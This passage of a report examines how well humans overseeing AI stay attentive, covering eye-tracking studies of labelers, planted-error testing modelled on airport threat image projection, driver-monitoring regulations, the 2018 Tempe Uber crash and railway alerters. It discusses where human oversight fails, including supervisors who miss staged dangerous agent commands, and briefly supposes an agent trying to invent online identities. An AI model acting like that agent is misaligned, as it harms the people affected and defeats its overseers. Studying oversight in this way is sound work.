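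The negative results for gaze and physiology also have limits. The researchers averaged the signals over whole tasks lasting several minutes, which could hide a brief lapse or a moment of surprise. They analysed general features of gaze, such as the number of fixations per minute, instead of whether participants had looked at the faulty line. The estimate for fixations was too imprecise to distinguish a useful effect from none. Nobody wore an EEG headset, so the study doesn't test brain recordings.

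The study also barely tested vigilance, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect and participants got a new problem every few minutes. They may have been alert throughout and missed defects because they chose poor tests or did not understand the code. If someone spent a night shift reviewing permission prompts, with one harmful command in a thousand, lapses in attention would probably cause a larger share of the misses, and physiological signals might work better.

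### Labelers comparing AI answers

Other researchers have recorded gaze while people judged AI output, mostly to study preferences. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated images and chose one image from each pair. Their eyes began to settle on the image they would choose about a second before they decided. Where they looked last predicted the choice with 76% accuracy. Excluding that, other features of their gaze predicted it with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

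Gaze also gave some indication of how sure people were. They switched between the images more often when their confidence was low (0.38 times a second) than when it was high (0.31). A model using the number of switches distinguished high confidence from medium or low with 66% accuracy in people it had not trained on. Response time alone gave 58%, and always guessing the more common category gave 55%. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using this to identify less reliable labels. It would help only a little with faults that reviewers don't notice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, flagging every unresolved defect where the participant's confidence was 3 or lower would have found 9 of the 43.

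Reading text takes longer than viewing an image and gives people more opportunities to skip parts. To track reading without eye trackers, de Langis and colleagues blurred the text and revealed it only around the mouse pointer. They paid 300 people to compare chatbot answers, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. People often skipped words near the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected. A labeler may be able to tell early that an answer is bad, but could miss a dangerous instruction in the last paragraph of a good answer.

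The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it used agreement between labelers. People who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the answers more often and read about 7% more slowly, but they covered almost the same share of the words, 57% compared with 58%. Slow reading here probably reflects a hard choice, so a rule that rewarded labelers for taking longer might favour those who happened to get the hardest pairs. The pointer also changes how people read, and some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

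In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read and rated pairs of chatbot answers while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. These labels came from the original dataset, not from the participants' own choices. The extra time may therefore reflect clumsy or confusing writing, and it doesn't show which participants were reading carefully.

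The evidence for code is thinner. *Cognitive Load. The Hidden Cost of Moving Fast with AI*, a research lab's newsletter, reports an eye-tracking experiment in which developers never looked at half of the AI's suggestions. People who are typing often have good reason to ignore what appears beside the cursor, so this would be alarming only if the developers had accepted the suggestions they didn't look at. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has viewed and for how long. It can show developers what they have looked at, which could remind them of a file they skipped. An experiment would be needed to find out whether it helps them find more faults.

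Two other projects could fill some of the gaps. Vincenzo De Lillo at George Mason University is using eye tracking and pupil size to study how perceived risk affects people's checking of AI output. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, proposes to combine EEG with eye tracking so that a chatbot can respond to its user's level of attention. To train the system, ten students would read a technical passage to represent high attention, and copy out the same sentence repeatedly to represent falling attention. Zhang also plans to ask the students about their attention and have experts correct the labels. Even so, the model might only learn to tell reading from copying, which may not help it detect a reviewer whose mind has wandered, because that reviewer is usually still looking at the page.

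## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can test whether reviewers catch faults by planting some and counting how many they catch. The count reflects attention, knowledge and judgement together, so the employer doesn't have to infer a reviewer's reliability from a brain rhythm or a pause. Schwaninger and Wales note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed the idea in 1964 in relation to radar operators and industrial inspectors. Today it is used mainly in airport security.

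### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun, so many airports show them fake ones. Threat image projection (TIP) merges a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.

A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button. If the weapon is a projected image, a message confirms the catch, and the screener inspects the bag again without the image. If there is no projection, the system reports this and staff check the bag itself. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe another message, which appears when a screener misses a projected weapon. The system records each hit and miss.

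Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall short of a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they can screen again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Screeners with higher TIP scores also tend to find more real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. The odds of finding it were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard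 deviation higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

A hit rate alone can mislead, because a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. TIP systems of this kind count rejected bags, but many of those actually break a rule, for example by containing too much liquid, so the count doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Without that rate, researchers can't calculate d′ from the data.

### The 20-minute limit

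Airports have also used planted images to examine a rule meant to protect attention. Under the original text of the European Commission's 2015 regulation on aviation security, people screening hold baggage or cargo should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least 10. The limit applies only when the images arrive without interruption. Screeners of cabin baggage have the same 20-minute limit.

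There is little evidence for this number. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners do a simulated task for 60 minutes, with or without breaks, and found no drop in performance in either group. But one image in eight contained a target, far more than at a checkpoint.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, then ran a four-month trial at an airport. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The average hit rates were 85.5% and 85.7%, respectively. During the longer sessions, hit rates held steady at low and average workloads but fell when images came quickly. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests they were searching less thoroughly or had become less willing to flag a bag. Screeners in the longer-session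 group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the trial doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found a clearer decline. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

The largest of these studies, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), used 642,035 planted images to compare work at the checkpoint with work in a remote room. Hit rates were about one percentage point higher in the remote room, and they fell slightly during sessions in both places. Both effects were small compared with the differences between screeners. Similarly, in the 2023 trial, differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in hits, while workload,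 time on task, time of day and the date together explained 1.8%. If AI review is similar, employers would gain more from selecting and training reviewers than from tracking their attention within a session. But screeners change tasks every 20 minutes or so, and the performance of someone who approves an agent's commands all afternoon may decline much further.

### Planted errors in AI work

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes the same test for any company that relies on human oversight of AI. The company would plant known errors, track what share reviewers find, and set limits beyond which the machine must leave the decision to a person. Neely's opinion column doesn't report a trial, but the method can be adapted to each kind of review.

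For labelers, the planted errors come in gold-standard items, whose answers experts have already agreed on. A gold pair might consist of a sound answer and a copy of it that cites an invented source. Labelers choose between two answers, so someone who picks at random will be right half the time. If a labeler gets 80% right, a simple correction for guessing suggests that they knew the answer in 60% of cases and guessed the rest. The experts must have good reasons for agreeing, because on questions of taste or values a gold item would measure conformity with their views.

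Testers can plant a defect, such as a missing permission check, in a change sent to a code reviewer. The coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues worked this way, as did Clover's planted suggestions. In a real project, the software must block the change from going live even if the reviewer approves it. Results come slowly because each review takes a long time. A developer who reviews eight changes a day, one in 20 of them with a planted defect, would need 25 working weeks to see 50 planted defects.

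A person supervising an AI agent can be sent a staged harmful request, such as one to delete a live database, which the software won't carry out even if they approve it. Such tests can show how often supervisors miss dangerous requests; in Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only about one in seven planted dangerous commands. If a supervisor reviews 100 requests an hour and 3% are staged, they would see 24 staged requests in an eight-hour shift.

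AI developers can avoid one weakness of the airport data by also planting items without errors, such as harmless commands that look alarming or correct functions written in an unusual style. These would show how often a reviewer objects without cause. The employer could then tell whether the reviewer is noticing less or has become more willing to approve.

### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 80%, but their true hit rate could easily be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. If an employer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

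[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here h is the measured hit rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted errors.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
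| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

A single shift is therefore an unreliable measure of one labeler's performance. Suppose a labeler reviews about 330 items in a shift, 10 of them planted. A labeler whose true hit rate has dropped to 60% will still catch 8 or more of the 10 about 17% of the time, and one who is still at 80% will catch 6 or fewer about 12% of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% between the two halves of a shift, the employer would need about 80 planted errors in each half, or about 2,700 items per half if 3% are planted. The formula also applies only if one miss doesn't make the next more likely. If misses cluster in a bad half-hour, a single shift is even less reliable as a measure of someone's usual performance.

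Airport data lead to similar numbers. In their four-year study, Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. A score needed 125 planted images on average to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. It needed 214 to reach 0.8, the least they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, and 481 to reach 0.9. The relation follows a standard formula:

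r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. With 10 images instead of 125, k is 0.08 and the reliability drops to about 0.16. Most of the difference between two screeners' scores for such a shift would be chance.

The method works much better for groups than for individuals. If 100 labelers each see 10 planted errors in one shift and catch 800 in total, the employer knows the team's hit rate to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to compare two interfaces or shift lengths, or to tell whether the team catches enough errors to serve as a safeguard.

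### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) describes an experiment that shows why an employer might want to count the errors reviewers catch instead of asking them how things are going. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system on each recording. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the sound also no longer matched its picture on the screen.

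Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six people mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not help overall, and in the last block these participants did worse than those who saw the advice first (52% against 65%). Their accuracy before seeing the advice did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. They seem to have changed correct answers because the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were about as accurate as before.

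Schlicker and colleagues did not measure attention. But participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and those in the cognitive-forcing group had already committed to an answer, so an attention sensor might well have shown that people were alert while following bad advice. A real malfunction could produce different results, since few systems fail this quickly or completely. The blocks also always came in the same order. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

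Planted cases test the machine as well as the reviewer. A hospital that ran recordings with known diagnoses through the system could have detected the malfunction without relying on physicians to notice it.

### What planted errors can miss

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images, and 34% looked unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, while others lay where no attacker would put them, such as on top of a small purse. When the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners may learn to spot flaws in the projection instead of the weapon. In the four-year study, screeners did better on TIP images than in the covert tests.

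Reviewers can also come to recognise planted items. The airport in that study used libraries of about 1,000 weapon images (some 250 objects, each shown from four angles) and replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Code reviewers could similarly learn to recognise planted defects if one language model writes them all in the same style. An employer could reduce this risk by planting real faults that earlier reviewers missed, and by retiring each one after a few uses.

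Planting errors also makes faults seem more common, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 with the search task modelled on baggage screening. In follow-up experiments, false alarms fell as misses rose, so people had mainly become less willing to report a target. A 2013 experiment found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners too.

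Suppose one AI output in 1,000 is faulty and the employer plants errors in 3% of outputs. Faults will seem about 30 times as common, and the ratio of sound to faulty items in the formula for β* will fall from 999 to about 31. This should make reviewers more willing to object, which is one reason airports use TIP. But the measured hit rate applies only while the planting continues. An employer who tests reviewers for a week and then stops will probably overestimate how many faults they catch afterwards. Planting more errors also leads to more false alarms and more time spent on errors that don't matter.

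An employer can plant only faults that someone has thought of, and this is the hardest limitation to fix. A radiologist could find every planted nodule and still miss the gorilla in the scan. A supervisor could likewise refuse every staged deletion but approve an agent's attempt to invent online identities, a fault nobody had imagined. Planting more varied errors broadens the test, but the hit rate still measures only how often the reviewer catches the faults in the set.

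### Between tests

A continuous signal could detect lapses between planted errors. In the 2023 airport trial, screeners on ordinary sessions saw about one planted image every seven or eight minutes. A three-minute lapse could easily fall between two of them, and planting images often enough to catch it would disrupt the work. A camera or a log of response times also records those three minutes, and could prompt a break or a second look at the affected items.

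Planted errors could also show whether the sensor can be trusted. The employer would plant errors both when the sensor reports a lapse and when it doesn't, then compare how often the reviewer catches them. The imaginary reviewer who lapses on 10% of outputs would catch 51% of the planted errors when the sensor reports a lapse and 69% when it doesn't. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 120 planted errors in each condition. A team could review that many in a few days, but one labeler would need weeks. If the catch rates were the same, the employer would have no reason to keep the sensor.

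## Driver monitoring in partly automated cars

Monitoring drivers in partly automated cars is a close precedent for monitoring AI overseers with sensors. Such a car steers, brakes and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver remains responsible and has to step in when it makes a mistake. Like an AI overseer, the driver supervises a machine that is usually right, and long stretches without a failure tempt the driver to do something else. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites a study in which people used to assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when they drove themselves. Mütze works for the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group that wants stricter limits than European regulators have set.

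### From camera to controlled stop

In a typical system, a small camera on the dashboard or steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft protocol from a European programme that rates new cars for safety, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the driver turns their head, and in a "lizard" movement only the eyes move. Software that tracks only the head would miss a driver who glances down at a phone without turning their head.

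The software then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen or the driver's lap. These zones are large, so an error of a few degrees matters much less than it would when working out which line of code a reviewer has read. When the driver's gaze leaves the zones that matter for driving, a timer starts.

UN Regulation 171 specifies how cars that continuously control both steering and speed must respond when the driver looks away. It applies in the EU but not in the United States. The table shows the latest permitted time for each step if the driver keeps looking away.

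| Time since the driver looked away | Required response | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, always with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control immediately | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | The start of a controlled stop | 600 m |

The car must also check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and warn the driver if they are off it for five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. If a driver ignores the warnings until the car begins to stop itself, and this happens more than once, the assistance must stay off until the driver restarts the car. The system can therefore limit the harm even if the driver never responds.

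Mütze thinks five seconds is too long. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But there is little evidence for any exact limit. A review for the European Commission found only one source, the same 2006 study, for a limit on the total time a driver's eyes are off the road. For the total time spent glancing at a distracting task, it found two contradictory limits.

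The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an April 2026 proposal to strengthen monitoring of disengaged drivers. A second April proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The driver's gaze direction would then become the main evidence of attention on those roads.

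### How well the EU's warnings have to work

The EU also requires new vehicles, whether or not they are automated, to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires the drowsiness warning by the time the driver reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

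The required system looks for signs of drowsiness in how the person drives, such as fewer small steering corrections, more large ones and more drifting within the lane. Carmakers may add physiological signals, but only as a supplement. The system only has to switch on above 70 km/h, partly because steering in towns varies too much for current technology to interpret.

The maker validates a system by testing it on at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes once they begin to feel tired. A warning counts as correct if the rating before or after it is 7 or higher. The maker may instead use EEG, PERCLOS or ratings of video by at least three sleep experts, but must show that the chosen threshold corresponds to the same level of sleepiness.

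The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% for tests on an open road. A system that barely passes is more likely to miss a drowsy driver than to warn one. If ten people each became drowsy once in a simulator, a system that warned five of them would pass. That result is compatible with a true detection rate from 24% to 76%, by the Wilson formula used earlier for planted errors.

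This test also does not limit false alarms. A device that sounded every few minutes would have a sensitivity of 100%. The regulation does, however, separately require makers to minimise errors. The Commission justifies the low threshold by citing the indirect measurement, differences between people and the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

This standard may be enough for a private alert, provided drivers don't rely on it, but it would be far too low for certifying attention. If an employer used a sensor that barely met the standard, the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that a reviewer was awake.

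The distraction rules became Regulation 2023/2590, and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) sets out their technical requirements. The camera mainly has to detect when the driver looks at an area more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as their lap. The car must then warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. Manufacturers may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. According to a UK government summary, the rules have applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024.

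The area excludes the windscreen and a margin of 10 degrees around it, so a phone or touchscreen mounted high on the dashboard may be outside the area. Mütze therefore calls systems that meet only the minimum "virtually useless". UN Regulation 171 is stricter on this point, because looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road.

The official spot-check can use a single test driver, who looks at up to 14 places in the car at two speeds. By default, the driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. If the system misses a glance, the testers can repeat that test twice, and the system fails only if it misses the glance in both retests. The European Commission says the retests allow for uncertainties inherent in all such systems.

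The retests make an unreliable system much more likely to pass. If a system missed one glance in five at random, the chance of missing the same place three times in a row would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it would pass all 28 tests about 80% of the time. Real misses are probably less random, since a camera may fail every time to capture the eyes of a driver looking at their left knee. Besides passing this spot-check, the maker must submit evidence from its own repeated tests with a representative range of drivers.

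Other countries may adopt similar standards. In 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation based on the EU's drowsiness rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026). A version of the distraction rules also came before the forum in March of that year (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026).

### Keeping the data in the car

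Both EU regulations require a "closed-loop system" that continuously records and keeps only the data it needs to work. The distraction system may use a camera but must not identify the person it films. The drowsiness system must normally work without biometric information, including facial recognition. The driver can switch off the warnings, but they come back on when the car next starts.

These limits suit a system that only warns the driver. The car has to detect that someone has looked down for 3.5 seconds, but it doesn't have to identify them or record how often they did it last month. An employer could give reviewers an alert under the same limits by processing the data on each reviewer's own computer and sending no copy to the manager. An employer who wanted to compare reviewers or audit their attention would have to keep much more data.

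### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A camera in the car recorded the operator, whose job was to sit in the driver's seat and take over when the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recording to reconstruct what she had been doing.

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to suppress hard braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene.

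The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down for the last time 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and phone records showed that the show was playing. Nobody had used the video to check her attention until after the pedestrian died.

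Uber's supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. The company told the NTSB that managers did random spot-checks, but it could not document how often, and the checks usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had used phones against company policy, then retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever examined video of the operator in the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand, and had received a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

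Uber could have found the problem without sophisticated software, by checking a few images from that drive. Out of ten chosen at random, three or four on average would have shown the driver looking down, and the chance that none did would have been under 2%. Nobody knows whether she behaved the same way on earlier drives, but the 18 known cases were reason enough to check. Five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars, and that person might have noticed the phone.

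A live warning during the last glance might have come too late. The EU's 3.5-second limit would have triggered it about 2.5 seconds before the impact, leaving little time to look up, see the pedestrian and brake. The UN's five-second limit would have triggered it just as the operator looked up anyway. A two-second limit would have warned her about four seconds before the impact. Warnings earlier in the drive would probably have been more useful, and the 26.5-second glance would have led to a controlled stop under the UN sequence.

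Better automatic braking might have prevented the crash whether or not the operator was watching. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving because it and Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate the benefit.

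### Safety drivers and remote operators

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera to monitor the one in the driver's seat. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video and decided whether to act. Uber said it used the system for coaching. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two.

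No regulator had required these measures. The NTSB recommended that the US road safety regulator make developers of self-driving cars submit safety reports, and check that their plans included adequate monitoring of test operators. It also recommended that Arizona require developers to have a plan for handling inattentive operators. But the NTSB can only recommend rules, and it's unclear whether US regulators now require every robotaxi developer to monitor its safety drivers.

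Some robotaxis no longer have a safety driver. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. Remote staff still oversee such cars, and their work is more like supervising AI agents from a desk than a safety driver's work is. UN Regulation 171 doesn't address their attention, since it covers assistance systems that work only with a belted driver in the driver's seat.

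### Does monitoring make drivers safer?

The IIHS has found that drivers often fail to pay attention even in cars that monitor them. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies by researchers from the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, the researchers linked Volvo's Pilot Assist to more distraction in all three groups of drivers who used it. In the second, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, and the researchers recorded how often they triggered its attention reminders. The Tesla monitored attention only through the force on the steering wheel, and the drivers adapted to the reminders.

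The drivers might have been even more distracted without monitoring, so these results don't show that it is useless. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare drivers of the same automated car with monitoring switched on and off. A better sensor might also produce different results, since measuring force on the steering wheel doesn't reveal where the driver is looking.

*Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices* (Cisler, Greenwood and colleagues, 2019) tested whether sensors could predict how quickly people noticed failing automation. Twenty-five people in a laboratory supervised a simulated car that changed lanes by itself. An arrow flashed about every 13 seconds, and one in five arrows indicated a failure. A low-cost eye tracker and heart monitor could not reliably predict how fast people responded. EEG alpha activity combined with variations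 in heart rate did better. However, the eye tracker measured how widely people's gaze was spread, not whether they were looking at the road, so the result provides little evidence about the gaze timers in real cars.

Evidence on crashes is weaker still. An IIHS study in 2024 found little sign that partial automation itself prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with partial automation (ProPILOT Assist) had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without any crash avoidance systems. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the automation, so other differences between the cars or their drivers probably explain it. A simple comparison of cars with and without driver monitoring could mislead in the same way, because newer cars are more likely to have monitoring and also tend to have better brakes and headlights.

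More recent work has not settled the question. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, published in August 2025, reports that owners of cars with Subaru's DriverFocus like it. The institute says such systems could prevent many crashes, but the figure it cites, almost 4,000 US road deaths involving distraction or drowsiness in 2023, does not estimate how many deaths the systems prevent. In August 2026 the IIHS found that police crash reports usually omit drivers' phone use, which makes it harder to measure any reduction in crashes caused by distraction.

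Giving drivers more to do may also help keep them engaged. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching off the automation. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars allow this were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel. Researchers would still have to check whether drivers behave as they said they would.

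### How far the comparison extends to AI review

A driver's gaze is useful evidence because the relevant information is nearly always in front of the car. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. Someone who looked up in time would probably have recognised the danger at a glance. Gaze is less useful evidence for a reviewer, who can look at a flawed argument for two minutes without noticing the flaw.

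UN Regulation 171 lets a car treat the driver as attentive again after a look at the road as short as 200 milliseconds, although the maker must have a way of dealing with repeated short glances. A reviewer could read about one word in 200 milliseconds. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds is almost certainly neglecting the road, but a reviewer who looks away from the page may be checking a source.

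The comparison works best for someone who supervises an agent live and must react to events on a screen. If the supervisor has left the desk or is watching television, a camera can detect it and the software can pause the agent, which is usually easier and safer than stopping a car on a motorway. A developer who reads the finished code an hour later doesn't need to be watching at any particular moment, so a gaze timer would add little.

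## Alertness monitoring on trains, in mines and in control rooms

Other industries were checking whether operators were awake long before carmakers were. Some limit working hours and take no physiological measurements, while others have tried cameras and EEG.

### Working hours and colleagues in nuclear plants

Control-room operators at nuclear power plants do work quite similar to an agent supervisor's. They watch a largely automated process that seldom goes wrong, and they have to step in when it does. American regulators have tried to keep them alert mainly by preventing fatigue. Rules the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 2008 limited operators to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, and normally required a break of at least ten hours between shifts.

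The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules included random drug and alcohol tests and required staff to report colleagues who seemed unfit to work. If someone looked too tired, a trained staff member had to assess them face to face. None of these steps measures attention directly, so they can miss an operator who has slept well but is daydreaming.

Colleagues can also help only if they report what they see. In 1987, long before the work-hour rules, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had been sleeping on duty for months.

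### Dead-man's pedals and alerters

Railways make drivers show that they are awake. The simplest device is the dead-man's handle or pedal, which stops the train if the driver releases it. It can detect a driver who has left the cab, but a heavy object or the driver's own collapsed body can hold it down.

A more demanding system, the SIFA, required drivers on West German trains to release a pedal or button at least once every 35 seconds. A lamp came on after 30 seconds and a horn sounded after 32.5. The train braked automatically at 35 seconds, or if the driver let go for more than five seconds. The railway treated correct operation of the SIFA as a guarantee that the driver was fit for service.

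Peter, Fuchs and colleagues tested that assumption in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (1983). They first interviewed about 50 train drivers, who said operating the device became "second nature" after several months. Some described drivers who snored with their eyes closed but still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded.

The researchers then had people operate a SIFA pedal in a dark, soundproof room with their eyes closed while connected to an EEG. One person's EEG showed long periods of low vigilance, down to light sleep, but they kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. The EEG showed a short burst of waking activity around each release. People seemed to wake just enough to move a foot, without becoming alert enough to deal with anything unexpected.

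Peter and colleagues designed the room to make people sleepy, did not have them drive a train, and published only sample recordings. The experiment therefore shows that people can operate the device while half asleep, but not how often drivers do. The interviews suggest that drivers also did this in real cabs.

It may have happened before a fatal collision in the United States. At about 3 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a freight train passed a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another train, killing three people. According to the NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991), the driver had been awake for more than 17 hours. His locomotive had a working alerter, which flashed a light and then sounded an alarm if he did not touch the controls for a while.

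The alerter should have activated about a minute after the engineer last moved the throttle. Because the train did not stop, investigators thought he had probably reset the alerter. He could have done this without fully waking, by touching the wiper switch in response to the flashing light, but they couldn't be certain that he was asleep. The NTSB recommended that the industry look into alerters that require some thought to reset. Earlier designs had interfered with engineers' work so much that engineers often tampered with the devices.

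Two Union Pacific freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, in 2014, killing two people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* found that both members of one crew had fallen asleep, and that an automatic horn had prevented the alerter from working, so the crew didn't have to make even a reflex response. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016) quotes the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying that alerters treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

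Even an alerter that works as intended may react too slowly. Mok, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, describes a device with a one-minute delay, during which a train at 100 km/h travels almost 1.7 km. Mok also cites industry figures that attribute 49% of the red signals passed by British trains to drivers' alertness and attention, and another 4% to drivers who were incapacitated or asleep. After a tram driver in Melbourne had a microsleep and two trams collided, the Victorian Government's *Final Report Trams 6008 and 6005 Collision Bourke Street 2 Aug 2017* (2023) warned that vigilance devices may not respond quickly enough and advised operators to consider monitoring fatigue as well.

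### Cameras in trams and trucks

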